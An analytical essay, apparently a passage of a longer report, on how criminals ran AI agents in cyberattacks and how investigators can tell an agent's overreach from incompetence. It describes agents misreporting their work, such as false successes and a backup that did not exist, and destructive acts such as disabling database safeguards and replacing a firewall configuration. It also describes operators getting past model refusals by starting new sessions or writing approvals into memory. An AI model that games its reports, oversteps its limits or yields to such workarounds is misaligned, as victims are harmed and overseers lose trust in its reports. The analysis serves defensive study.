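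The logs confirm that the prompts were off. They also indicate that the operator told the agent to list a folder of office documents and personnel records. Somebody was therefore assigning tasks, so this case is "goal and results" rather than "schedule". Hunt.io says the agent largely drove the attack, but the five output files Hunt.io describes individually are not enough to support that claim. They cover searches for ways to gain higher privileges and listings of files. Hunt.io could not establish how the intruder first got in, and it found no evidence that documents had left the network.

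Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that nine of the twelve agents in BOSSAI, the system that Acronis investigated, were active and that they could not communicate with one another. The operator carried results between them by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another to continue an attack. Each transfer gave him a chance to review the work, but Acronis says that he gave the agents excessive autonomy and instructed them not to bother him. His constant involvement in moving text between agents doesn't show that he checked it. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations but collected data or accessed systems at only about ten, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

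Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a May 2026 session from another Hermes operator and found no operator input after the initial task. The agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, searched for installations of one software product and gave up on it when its attempts failed. It then compared ten families of products, picked another and began probing systems that ran it. The lack of recorded input doesn't prove that the agent worked without further instructions, because the operator also sent it commands through Telegram, and some messages may not have survived.

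*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an agent that the security company Symantec described in October 2026. Its developers designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using about 74 tools. That is the most dramatic figure of any case here, but this case also has the least evidence of what the agent did. Symantec captured the agent's full instructions with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so the figure is only a design limit, and nobody has published a run of that length. The instructions show how much oversight the developers were prepared to give up, but the agent can't be placed on the scale until somebody recovers a record of it at work.

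The next table answers three of the four questions for the cases with a record of conduct. Where the agent depended on a company's model, the table lists the provider among those who could have stopped the agent.

| Operation | Oversight | Who chose targets | Approval of risky acts | Who else could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 extortionist | Goal and results | Operator and agent | Confirmations off | Anthropic |
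| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Key steps; schedule for upkeep | Operator | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007) | Schedule for collection; closer direction in break-ins | Operators, with additions from automated sweeps | Not reported | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Goal and results | Operators, partly from mass searches | Not reported | Anthropic |
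| Russian-speaking extortionist (GTG-50020) | Goal and results | Operator | None in the unsupervised workflow | Anthropic, for work on its models |
| Political intruder (GTG-50029) | Mixed | Operator | Not reported | Anthropic, for work on its models |
| Credential harvester | Goal and results, provisionally | Operator's list | 121 patterns approved in advance | Not reported |
| BOSSAI | Goal and results | Operator, with agents filtering | Agents had orders not to bother the operator | No provider, for the local models |
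| Thai finance ministry | Goal and results | Operator | Prompts off | Not reported |
| DeepSeek agent | Goal and results | Agent, after an initial task | Permission checks removed | DeepSeek |

The gaps in the approval column limit the evidence. Most of these operators wanted to copy data, and the published accounts cover what they took in far more detail than who authorised irreversible commands. For instance, Anthropic attributes the tampering with a victim's backups to the political intruder but does not say whether a person or an agent proposed it.

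### What the operators kept for themselves

Anthropic reports growing autonomy, with two caveats. First, humans kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in selecting targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. Second, more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

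Later events in Taiwan fit the point about money. Authorities there allege that hackers sold data from emergency calls to funeral companies, which could then approach families shortly after a death, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026). Police searched eight addresses on 12 and 13 November. Three people are under investigation and two are in detention, but no court has convicted anyone, and the authorities haven't tied the suspects to every attack that Acronis found. If the allegation is right, people arranged the sale, and more than one person may have been reading what the agents produced, although Acronis attributes the system to a single operator.

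Operators keep less control over target selection. GTG-10007's reconnaissance workflow added what it found in each round to the target list for the next. In Thailand, BOSSAI's agents picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions before they collected data from three universities. The DeepSeek agent chose both the product to attack and the individual systems. It sampled about 100 addresses from more than 25,000 candidates and probed roughly 40 of them. In cases like these, a human chooses a country or an industry and the agent chooses the victims. A report that "a human selected the targets" could mean that the person named specific organisations or only a category, so it is worth checking which.

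The DeepSeek case also supports treating autonomy and severity separately. Its autonomous campaigns compromised nothing, while the same operator, working by hand with conventional tools, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Similarly, GTG-10007's thirteen unattended agents gathered open material, while the data of students at an education company came from an actual intrusion. These comparisons are rough. Unit 42 stresses that the autonomous attempts in the DeepSeek case failed narrowly, because the targets happened to have protective settings, and the ShinyHunters affiliates did enormous damage with agents that performed nearly all the work in one of their thefts. Autonomy affects harm mainly through volume, because each attempt takes less labour and more targets become worth trying.

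The premise of weak supervision therefore holds only in part. Most of these operators exercised little control over individual commands but a good deal over money and the general direction of the attack. They watched what affected their own interests, so they had a fair chance of noticing a fault that spoiled a ransom demand but much less chance of noticing one that only hurt a stranger.

Even the narrower premise may partly reflect how the cases were discovered. Investigators learned about BOSSAI and both Hermes operators from exposed servers, and people who leave their servers exposed probably supervise their agents less closely than others do. Anthropic's cases avoid this particular bias because the company sees accounts whether or not their users are careful. Those cases include the operators with the tightest human control over targeting.

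### Delegation and the power to stop

An operator who sets a goal and leaves the agent unwatched has delegated decisions but has not lost control in the strict sense, so long as they can take those decisions back by some ordinary act, such as typing a new instruction, ending the process or cancelling the account that pays for the model. The Russian espionage group could leave its phishing workflows alone for long periods and still edit them when it wanted to.

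None of these reports describes an operator who tried to stop an agent and failed. This offers limited reassurance, because the reports also contain few clear attempts to stop one. Some records show operators arguing with models that refused to help, but those disputes were about starting work. The records give little evidence of how the agents would have reacted to an order to abandon a task halfway through.

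An operator may also have less power to stop an agent than they assume, because ending the model's session doesn't end everything the agent has started. A scheduled job will run again at its next set time, and malware on a victim's machine will keep running without the model. The malware in the Thai case was built to shut down on a set date and stay silent outside set working hours, both to make it harder to detect. Hunt.io mentions no comparable limit on the agent.

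People other than the operator can sometimes shut an agent down too. Anthropic banned the accounts in its cases, and OpenAI's safety systems disabled an account that the company links to the DeepSeek agent's operator. A company can do this only if the agent depends on its service. BOSSAI's attacking agents ran almost entirely on local copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot monitor or withdraw. Somebody had also removed the models' safety training. No provider could cut the agents off, so stopping them was left to the operator, the companies that rented him servers, or the police. Banning an account would also be less effective against an agent like Symantec's, which moves between other people's AI services, because it could keep using its other accounts.

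### Noticing that something is wrong

An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to press it. To catch a fault, the operator has to look at something that shows it, look soon enough, and understand what they see.

An operator who can stop an agent at any time may still leave a fault running for hours before recognising it. Suppose the operator checks the agent every *T* hours and recognises an existing fault at each check with probability *p*. If the fault begins at a random moment, the first check comes *T*/2 hours later on average, and the operator needs an average of 1/*p* checks to recognise the fault, so the expected delay is *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) hours. Take a hypothetical agent that performs one action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and whose operator checks it every eight hours. If the operator always recognises the fault at the first check, it lasts four hours on average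 and the agent performs 1,440 actions. If they recognise it only half the time, the averages rise to twelve hours and 4,320 actions.

The value of *p* depends heavily on what the operator knows, though the formula treats it as fixed. The operator of the bulk-mail system in the Cisco Talos study was an experienced mailer but a weak programmer. He questioned a report that showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, because a perfect delivery rate on old addresses is hard to believe. He would have been less likely to spot a mistake in the code. The OALABS novice could hardly have judged the agent's technical work. The credential harvester's tools contained inaccurate labels and functions that did not work as described, and an audit log written by such tools may repeat their errors.

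A high volume of output also lowers *p*. BOSSAI's agents produced more than one person could manage, and much of it was wrong. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the high- and critical-severity findings from one of BOSSAI's testing tools were false positives, and that some agents recorded failed tests as successes. In one case a scanner reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. An operator who has investigated many false alarms has good reason to skim later reports, including any that describe a real problem. Some operators, including the political intruder and GTG-50020, automated part of this checking. Retesting can remove false findings, but it would not reveal that an agent had broken into something its operator wanted left alone, because the retest would only confirm that the break-in worked.

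Omissions are even harder to notice. During a search related to Mexico, a BOSSAI agent came across a Honduran military system and dropped it as out of scope. Acronis presents this as an ironic result of the order not to bother the operator, who might have wanted the target, but going by the published information, the agent may have been following its instructions correctly. Either way, it settled a doubtful question about its own limits without asking, and the operator could not have learned from its list of successes that the question had come up. The agent did less than it might have this time, but if it resolved the next doubt by doing more, an operator who had told it not to ask would be no more likely to find out.

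The DeepSeek agent did make a mistake in that other direction, one that harmed its operator. A Telegram command led it to start a file server, which it ran in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This publicly exposed API keys, target lists, command history and the agent's own session logs. Unit 42 judges the exposure unintentional, since elsewhere the operator had emptied directories after use and limited the storage of chats. One command would have closed the server, but it stayed up long enough for Unit 42 to find the operation through it.

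## Deciding whether the agent went beyond its operator's intent

Running a file server was probably part of the job the DeepSeek agent had been given. The agent seems to have done that job badly, and the server hurt the person who ran the agent. It would be a different problem if the agent had opened the server unasked. The damage would look the same in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell whether the agent disobeyed.

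### A test in four steps

To call an act overreach, an investigator has to show two things. Whether the operator asked for the act depends on what they communicated. Whether they would have approved it concerns a decision they may never have made, which the investigator has to reconstruct. It helps to ask four questions in order:

1. What did the operator tell the agent to do, and what did they forbid?
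2. If the instructions don't mention the act, does a reasonable reading of the goal allow it?
3. Did the act serve the operator's interests?
4. How did the operator react on learning of it?

An agent did not go beyond its operator's intent if the operator explicitly ordered the act, however terrible it was. If the operator had explicitly prohibited the act, the agent nearly always did overreach, unless the operator later lifted the ban. Instructions include standing files and stored memories as well as typed prompts, so it matters who wrote them. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) notes that Hermes, the agent program used in the Thai case, writes and edits its own "skills", or stored instructions for recurring tasks. A rule that an agent wrote for itself is poor evidence of what its operator wanted, unless the operator read it and kept it.

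The second question is whether a competent person doing the same job would have treated the step as part of it. The standard is the operator's purpose, not the law. Cisco Talos describes a Portuguese-speaking operator who often named only the outcome they wanted. In one session the agent wrote a testing tool, ran into a web firewall and disguised its requests to get through. The operator didn't need to order the disguise, because getting past the firewall was part of the task.

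If an agent's action harms its operator's interests, that suggests the operator would have refused it. A benefit is weaker evidence that the operator would have approved, because criminals also turn down profitable steps that are too risky. Their interests can also conflict, as when a thief wants more data but also wants to stay unnoticed.

The operator's reaction can be the most direct evidence of what they wanted but didn't say. It comes last because investigators rarely have it and because knowing the outcome affects how the operator reacts. Operators might be delighted by the lucky result of a gamble they would have forbidden, or furious about the failure of an attempt they would have approved. Their silence is evidence only if they knew what had happened.

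The verdict is overreach if the agent broke a limit that was still in force. It is also overreach if the act fell outside any reasonable reading of the goal and the operator's interests or reaction indicate that they would have refused it. If the operator ordered the act, or it was an ordinary means to the goal, the agent stayed within its operator's intent. If the answers conflict or the necessary records are missing, the verdict should be "cannot be determined". Any published count should list unclear cases under that heading, because if they were sorted into yes and no, the count would partly reflect the investigators' guesses.

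Agents also disappoint their operators in ways that have little to do with overreach.

| Departure | What the agent does | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Takes a step the operator neither asked for nor would have approved | A broken limit, or an act outside the job that the operator had reason to reject |
| False reporting | Tells the operator something untrue about its work | A conflict between the agent's message and the results it had received |
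| Incompetence | Tries to do what the operator wants and does it badly | Failed results, followed by more attempts at the same goal |
| Refusal | Declines all or part of the task | An objection, with the requested work left undone |

A single run can contain several of these. An agent might break a system by mistake, exceed its limits while trying to repair it, and then report that everything works.

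### Goals that leave the answer open

The test works well when an operator has written down limits. One workspace in the Talos collection belonged to somebody who appeared to be a legitimate security researcher working for rewards. Its instruction file listed permitted and forbidden systems, excluded some classes of weakness, and restricted the agent to tests that didn't require logging in. If the agent had logged in to an account, the first question would have been enough to establish that it went beyond its operator's intent.

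The retailer campaign in Sela's report looks very different. Sela works for Gambit Security, the company that recovered the operator's server. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attack projects against online retailers and other companies, and compromised at least 27 of them. An attack program called Cairn received a target and an objective, such as administrator access, then ran for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped. The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, only a few per target. One prompt was "read the vulnerability report and start", and another asked whether there was "anything worth doing here".

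Almost any step that leads to access is a reasonable reading of "start". The operator may never have considered whether the agent should add a new administrator to a shop's blog, for example. In that case, better logs wouldn't reveal the operator's intention, because there wasn't one. An investigator can still ask what the operator would have said if consulted. But an operator who judges each step by whether it works may have no settled answer. They might approve the new account at first, then object when it sets off an alarm.

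Deciding whether agents went beyond their operators' intent is also harder when the work is divided among several agents. Talos describes a toolkit named Hephaestus that split intrusions among more than a dozen types of agent, none of which had the full objective. Each agent could follow its instructions while the combined system did something the operators would have rejected. The agents' conduct therefore has to be compared with what the operators wanted from the whole system, which may not appear in any single agent's prompt.

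Investigators sometimes have no record of the operator's instructions. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on a group of British schools that the security company Bitdefender investigated. The intruder linked the schools' separate account directories and used the links to reach more schools. Retries of a failed command came 40 to 101 seconds apart, no matter how much of the command had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries. If so, a human probably decided to spread the attack. But Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine and couldn't tell whether a person was copying text to and from a model by hand. Investigators can't determine from this evidence whether any step went beyond the operator's intent.

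### The agent that attacked Telegram apps

A Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos study built an agent on OpenClaw and gave it the persona "Alex, a black-hat pentester". A black-hat pentester, or penetration tester, is a criminal who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. The operator also gave the agent a memory, a working method and a lot of material on stealing cryptocurrency. The agent targeted Telegram Mini Apps, small applications that run inside the messaging service. The operator first guided the agent through the work, then switched it to an autonomous mode in which it probed a list of apps and reported the faults it found.

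The agent's reports document real break-ins. In at least one case, it copied an app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. It also extracted the secret token that controls the app's Telegram bot, played the in-app economy until it topped the leaderboard, and staged a withdrawal.

By itself, an instruction to probe apps and report faults might not cover copying a whole database, since a lawful tester would normally prove the weakness with far less. But this operator had set the agent up as a criminal and given it material on draining wallets, so theft was a natural part of the job. Other files also show an interest in theft. They included a rebuilt copy of one victim's app that sent wallet traffic to the operator's own server, and a separate program for administering the copy. Copying the database and preparing the withdrawal served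 that interest, so both acts are misuse, even though the agent chose the steps. Talos reports that the agent staged the withdrawal, but not that money left the app.

According to the agent's operational diary, it renamed a target's bot to a defacement label, a name that announces a break-in, and watched how the app's payment channel reacted. This could easily have hurt the operator, because a victim who saw the new name could replace the stolen token and cut off the route to the money. But the agent may have been testing whether control of the bot gave it influence over payments, which would have been useful to a thief. It also might have treated vandalism as part of its criminal hacker persona, and the operator who chose that persona arguably invited some of that behaviour.

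The renaming is probably the best candidate for overreach among the acts in the Talos study, but it has to be classed as "cannot be determined". It would be misuse if the operator had already ordered the agent to deface bots, while a complaint from the operator afterwards would suggest overreach. The diary entry, as Talos summarises it, does not show that either happened. The entry is also the agent's own account, so a careful investigator would first check with Telegram or the victim that the name had changed.

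### The November 2025 espionage campaign

How much work an agent does is weak evidence of whether it went too far. In November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organisations. LinkTek's *When AI Agents Follow Instructions Too Well* (2026) recounts Anthropic's well-known estimate that Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But people selected the targets and approved escalation at important points. Anthropic now calls the group behind the campaign GTG-10002 and counts it among those that built their own autonomous attack frameworks.

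The estimate describes how the work was divided, not whether the agent followed its operator's intent. An agent that did 90 percent of the work could still have done exactly what its operator wanted, while one that did only 5 percent could have ruined the operation. Here humans kept the choices that most affected the campaign's direction, and a state-sponsored group had an obvious interest in the access and data that the agent gathered. The escalations they approved were within their intent, almost by definition. The steps between approvals are harder to judge, because an operator can only approve what the agent presents. LinkTek's summary contains no sign of overreach in those steps, but it isn't detailed enough to reveal any.

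How much an approval counts also depends on whether the agent reported accurately. If an agent says that a stolen password works when it doesn't, or that a system is more valuable than it is, the operator may approve a step they would have refused if they had known the facts. That step was formally authorised, but the approval shouldn't count for much.

The operators also told the agent that it was doing legitimate security work, so what they told it differed from what they wanted. If Claude had behaved as an honest tester, noting the weaknesses and leaving the data alone, it would have followed the cover story and defeated the operators' purpose. The test has to compare the agent's conduct with the operators' real purpose, as far as the evidence reveals it. Otherwise, an agent that did exactly what its operators wanted could appear to have exceeded its instructions merely because they described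 a fictitious job.

A campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 raises the question of whether an agent goes beyond its operator's intent when it proposes a new target. Gambit attributes the campaign to one operator and, according to LinkTek, documented 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-run commands across 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Gambit reported breaches at nine organisations, which the Mexican authorities dispute. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems at a Mexican water* reports that at one target, a water utility, Claude identified a management interface for industrial equipment as a high-value target and helped develop a path towards it. The attackers never reached the control systems.

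AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* quotes the industrial security company Dragos as saying that Claude "independently identified" the importance of these systems. This looks like initiative within a broad goal rather than an agent widening its own mission. Pointing out a target is different from attacking it, and an operator who types a prompt every few commands has plenty of chances to decline. The attack later attempted to cross into the industrial network, which suggests that the operator accepted the idea. The suggestion was still dangerous, since a break-in at a water utility can affect far more than data, and the operator might never have recognised the interface without help.

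The Aurora ransomware operation is at the other end of the range. Eon, which sells backup services, reports that CloudSEK concluded the evidence shows no independent action by the agent, and that Gambit described operators steering it session by session. An agent can still make mistakes under such close direction, but it has less opportunity to pursue a course of action its operator never chose.

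### Mistakes and false reports

The bulk-mail operator objected to his agent's work more openly than anyone else in the Talos study. He wanted to find out which old email addresses still worked, and the agent built a system that sent real messages to them. His instructions described the results he wanted and left the method to the agent. When something broke, he wrote "figure out what is exactly wrong". Over the five recorded sessions, Gmail began limiting how much of the mail it accepted because the messages kept failing an authentication check. The system queued far more mail than it could deliver, and a memory fault crashed one of the dashboards. At one point the operator demanded "the chronology... who changed what and when?"

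The third and fourth questions count against the agent, since its work hurt the operator's business and he complained. But by the second question, it did not overreach, because writing code, changing settings and repairing the mail system were exactly what he had delegated. The agent was incompetent at the job it was given. Investigators who relied on the operator's reaction alone would wrongly conclude that it had gone beyond his intent.

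The implausible statistics are harder to classify. The perfect delivery rate he questioned was almost certainly wrong. If the agent took the figure from a faulty counter it had built, the error is another engineering failure. If its record already showed bounced messages and it claimed perfect delivery anyway, it was reporting falsely. Talos also describes contradictory bounce statistics, which fit a broken system better than deliberate deceit. The tool output the agent had read before making each claim would show which explanation is correct.

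False reporting deserves its own category even when nobody can establish a motive, because an operator won't know to correct a problem that the agent has reported as fine. JadePuffer's agent recorded a backup that Clark could not find, which shows how much may depend on one false entry. Some agents do report failure accurately. In the Talos study, a Chinese-speaking operator ordered an agent to try to take over a video-streaming server. The agent tried repeatedly, failed, and recorded the failure and the reason for it.

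Gambit's August 2026 research documents a more consequential mistake by an agent. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes how a suspected affiliate of the ransomware group The Gentlemen used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations in late June. At an Australian energy utility, the agent tried to change the settings of a firewall, a device that controls traffic into a network. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, and the firewall became unreachable.

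Changing the firewall was part of the intrusion, so the agent had not strayed from the task. The outage was probably against the attacker's interests, because although a ransomware group eventually wants to disrupt its victim, an early outage attracts attention and may cut off the intruder's access. Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026), a software company's commentary on Gambit's research, says the attacker had not intended disruption. On another occasion in the same campaign, according to Rankiteo's *Australian energy utility*, the agent restored a firewall's original settings to avoid detection.

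Whether the agent overreached depends on whether its operator would have let it replace the entire configuration of a working firewall after a smaller change had failed. If the operator would have accepted the risk, the agent was merely incompetent. It overreached in its choice of means, even though its aim was authorised, if the operator would have refused because the danger was plain beforehand. The act should be judged by what was foreseeable at the time, so that an unlucky outcome is not mistaken for disobedience. On the published evidence, incompetence is more likely, but overreach remains possible.

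Rankiteo, which collects reports of security incidents, also quotes the agent: "Yeah, I screwed up I shouldn't have done a full config restore." The "yeah" reads like a reply to a complaint, but Rankiteo doesn't quote the message before it, and the agent could have written the same words in a running commentary on its own work. If it was a reply, this would be a rare exchange in which an attacker confronted an agent about damage it had caused. The admission also came after the failure, so it doesn't show what the agent expected when it uploaded the file.

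### Refusal as a departure from intent

A criminal's agent that refuses to help departs from its operator's intent as clearly as one that overreaches, but the refusal benefits the public. A count of departures from intent would therefore include some of the best behaviour in these logs along with some of the worst.

Talos's denial-of-service case shows the problem within one conversation. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The operator first said he wanted to test protections he had built for his home network. The model asked about the targets, accepted the answers and wrote the software. The operator then complained that his bots, the machines meant to send the traffic, weren't connecting properly. Later messages mentioned Android televisions, and he seemed to already control nearly 2,000 of them.

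The model began to object as the machines connected. The operator replied that they were his own virtual machines (software imitations of computers) and that the strange addresses were there "to simulate real traffic". The model's objections grew stronger as the conversation went on, and Talos notes that the operator constantly had to persuade it to continue. By then it had already delivered the basic tool.

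The agent built something that could attack strangers while it was following the operator's wishes, and it became less dangerous when it departed from them. A measure based only on obedience would therefore count the harmful half of the conversation as a success and the helpful half as a failure. The agent's objection was useful even though it came late, because the operator understood little of the code and needed help to keep it working.

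Operators sometimes also object to honesty. Anthropic reports that in one influence operation linked to Russian state media, the model marked certain claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The caveats went against the operator's intent but would have helped readers. In another operation, in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw security forces against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead.

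For each departure, it is better to record both whether the agent went against its operator and whether it did more to other people as a result, or less. An agent that refuses to delete a victim's files and one that deletes them against orders have both disobeyed, but only the second exercised power that nobody had granted.

When a commercial model refuses to attack a website, it is usually following limits that its developer trained into it. The operator has lost some control over the agent, but the developer's limits have held. Those limits can also hold only in part. Talos quotes a model that would confirm certain faults by reading data but would not create, change or delete anything on a live system, whatever the operator said about a reward programme. A cautious human supervisor would probably also have set the limit at irreversible acts.

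Open refusal also helps with control because the operator knows about it. An agent that pretended to cooperate while secretly sabotaging the tool might prevent the same crime, but it would be deceiving its operator. Developers would have reason to worry even if they approved of the result, because the agent could do the same to an honest user it had misjudged. A log full of failures can't by itself rule out sabotage. In the bulk-mail case, though, Talos describes ordinary engineering faults that the agent kept trying to fix, and nothing in the account suggests that it was holding back.

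The bulk-mail agent at first objected that many of the recipients had never signed up with the operator's company, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It reversed its position solely because he then claimed that they were former users. The names of the mailing lists suggested that the addresses had come from elsewhere, but the agent invented an explanation for them. The operator had himself described the lists as separate audiences, so the explanation hardly deceived him. It harmed the recipients, because the agent's objection had been their only protection in that conversation.

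Many refusals were equally temporary. Help Net Security reports that Claude stopped during an intrusion by The Gentlemen affiliate after recognising a live system that belonged to an organisation with no confirmed permission. The attacker opened a new session and claimed to have authorisation, and the agent complied. According to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, the attackers in the Mexican campaign turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped helping. The retailer campaign's operator used an older Claude model because newer ones had refused. The operator of the fraud chatbot in the Talos study tried to prevent refusals by writing into the model's permanent memory that every target was approved.

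These workarounds make refusal less useful for safety, but they also show that the operators remained in charge. When an agent refused to do the work, its operator could still start again, change models or give up.

### The scarcity of surprised criminals

The most useful evidence of overreach would be a log in which an agent does something extra and its operator tells it to stop. Many criminals in the published cases were dissatisfied, but because their agents did too little or did it badly. The bulk-mail operator disputed figures, the denial-of-service operator complained about bots that wouldn't connect, and a would-be bug hunter kept telling the model to try harder. No account discussed here clearly shows a criminal objecting because an agent had gone too far. The case involving the energy utility's firewall comes closest, but the operator's side of the exchange is missing.

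We would expect such an objection in the retailer campaign. Sela reports that in one breach the agent's own cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. The operator had suggested cleanup, or at least approved it. He told the agent in several prompts to remove traces, and in one he distinguished files to leave alone from traces to clear: "leave the ones in the container, clear the traces on the target". But destroying a shop's data probably hurt his profits, because he had planted card-stealing code on five companies' websites, and such code earns money only while customers keep buying.

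The attacker's playbook seems to weaken those facts as evidence of overreach. Sela found that its written procedures already contained deletion and cleanup steps that could disrupt a company. An agent that followed them may have done exactly what it was told, with results that whoever wrote them hadn't thought through. If the operator wrote those steps, the destruction looks like the result of a badly designed instruction. If Hermes wrote them and the operator never read them, the case for overreach is stronger. The verdict for now is "cannot be determined".

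A lack of recorded objections is weak evidence that overreach is rare. For an objection to become public, the operator has to notice the act, object to it in writing, and leave a record that somebody finds and publishes. In an invented example, operators notice 30 percent of their agents' overreach and object in writing to 80 percent of what they notice, and 70 percent of those objections are later published. Only about 17 percent of overreach would then lead to a published objection. If an investigator initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a given agent had overreached, finding no objection would lower that estimate only to about 17 percent.

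The true rates are unknown, and weak supervision probably makes the first one low. Vague goals also give operators less to object to, because they set few limits for an agent to exceed. Some of the missing evidence may still exist. The logs on the retailer campaign's server preserve prompts the operator typed himself, and Sela describes the findings as interim. Any message he sent shortly after the data disappeared could show whether he was alarmed, indifferent or pleased.

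## Separating accidental damage from intended harm

An agent can stay within its operator's intent and still do damage the operator never wanted. This may have happened in the retailer campaign, where the operator wanted traces removed and a shop lost its data. *Collateral damage* is harm that the operator did not aim at, whether to bystanders, to the victim in ways the operator didn't plan, or to the operator. Only some of it is accidental in the ordinary sense. If a thief knows that a theft will hurt the victim's customers and goes ahead anyway, the harm to them is not accidental, even if the thief did not aim at it.

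Damage done by a criminal's agent is evidence of weak control if the operator didn't foresee it and would have prevented it. If the operator foresaw the damage and accepted it, it is mostly evidence of indifference to other people, which is expected of a criminal. JadePuffer, the extortion operation that Sysdig reported in July 2026, helps distinguish the two because the break-in succeeded but almost everything that should have made it profitable went wrong.

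### What JadePuffer's agent did

The agent entered through an internet-facing Langflow server, using a flaw that the developers had fixed in newer versions. It collected the credentials it found, copied the server's database of user records and searched the internal network for other services. Clark also found that the agent had scheduled a job to contact the attacker's infrastructure every 30 minutes.

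The agent then moved to a separate database server, which held business data in MySQL, a common database program, and ran Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to work together. The agent logged in with the database's administrator password. According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark has clarified that a person found the initial credentials for the attack.

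The agent gave itself an administrator account in Nacos, but its first login failed, probably because it had stored a blank where the encoded password should have been. In the 31-second correction, it deleted the account and created it again by a different method. The next login worked. The agent also spent about eight minutes looking for a way out of the database program and into the underlying machine, though Clark doesn't report that it found one.

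The agent then generated a random encryption key, made an encrypted copy of the Nacos settings, and deleted the originals along with their change history. It left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it inserted a new version of the note, which gave the number of encrypted items as 1,342. Most accounts of the case repeat this figure, which is the agent's own, although the agent could easily have counted the rows to get it. The agent also claimed in the note to have encrypted customer data and personal information, but the code that Clark published encrypts only the settings.

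Finally, the agent deleted whole databases. In its comments, it ranked them by expected return, and it added one database because it was the largest. One deletion failed because another database depended on the data, and MySQL blocks such deletions by default. The agent turned this protection off, deleted the database and turned the protection back on. The published code does not encrypt these databases before deleting them, so without a backup, no decryption key could have restored them. There is no evidence of the backup that the agent had recorded.

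The agent clearly deleted the databases on purpose, since it selected them and overcame an obstacle to deleting them. But the operator may not have wanted them deleted, and the agent may have deleted them only because it had wrongly recorded that copies existed.

### Whether the key was really lost

Clark writes that the code printed the key once and never stored or transmitted it, so the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. That is a fair description of the code, but copies of the key may have survived elsewhere.

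JadePuffer's agent evidently read the output of its commands throughout the attack, since it corrected errors it could only have learned about from that output. If the agent also received the printed key as output, the key entered its session log, and an operator who kept the log also had the key. Printing the key would then have been a careless way to save it. Sysdig couldn't see the operator's side, so outsiders don't know whether this happened.

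The key also reached the database server, because the agent put it in the command that told MySQL to encrypt the settings. MySQL's manual warns that values given to its encryption functions can appear in readable form in the server's logs. A log of every query would have preserved the key, but MySQL leaves that log off by default. Another log, which administrators use to copy changes to a second server, could have preserved it if the log recorded full commands rather than only the changed data. A recording of the traffic between the two machines would also have contained the key, unless the connection was encrypted.

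Sysdig may even have had the key. Clark describes the output of several other commands, so the company's sensors on the Langflow machine could have captured this command's output too, though the post doesn't mention it. The settings were probably lost, but "unrecoverable" is too strong unless someone has searched these records.

Sensors of that kind would be natural on a decoy. Sysdig never calls the Langflow machine a decoy, but Clark refers to the text planted for the intruder and to a file saved "inside the jail", a common term for a closed-off environment. Stronger evidence is that the machine still had the same flaw when JadePuffer returned to it after Sysdig had published the case. A company that had just read about its own break-in would probably have fixed it. If the machine was a decoy, the damage there hurt nobody, and the real loss fell on the owner of the database server. Sysdig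 hasn't disclosed who that was, and Brandefense, another security company, points out that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the incident.

### Three explanations

The agent may simply have made mistakes. A language model that sets out to extort a company will tend to produce something that looks like ransomware, with a note, a payment address and an encryption step, because its training data contains many descriptions of such attacks. JadePuffer's agent was good at fixing faults that made something fail immediately, such as the rejected login. But failing to save the key or using a stranger's Bitcoin address wouldn't have made anything fail during the attack, so the agent had no feedback to help it correct those mistakes.

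Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* concludes that the agent took the payment address from public documentation and probably invented the backup server. The second conclusion is doubtful, because Breached.Company, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that a person had provided a staging server for stolen data. If that was the server in the agent's comment, the agent didn't invent it, but the agent could still have been wrong about the data being there.

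The operator may instead have wanted to destroy the data. An operator with that aim would need neither a key nor a working payment address, and could use a ransom note to make sabotage look like ordinary crime. The agent deleted unencrypted databases, which fits this explanation well. But it also kept an encrypted copy of the settings, which a saboteur could have deleted, and it went back to add a precise count to the note. Trend Micro judges that the case was closer to destruction than to a working extortion scheme, but it bases this on the outcome, which may not have been what the operator intended.

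An unskilled operator might also have written the agent a plan for a ransomware attack, or had a chatbot write it, and left an example address where their own belonged. The agent would then have followed the plan as written, perhaps including a line about a backup that nobody had made.

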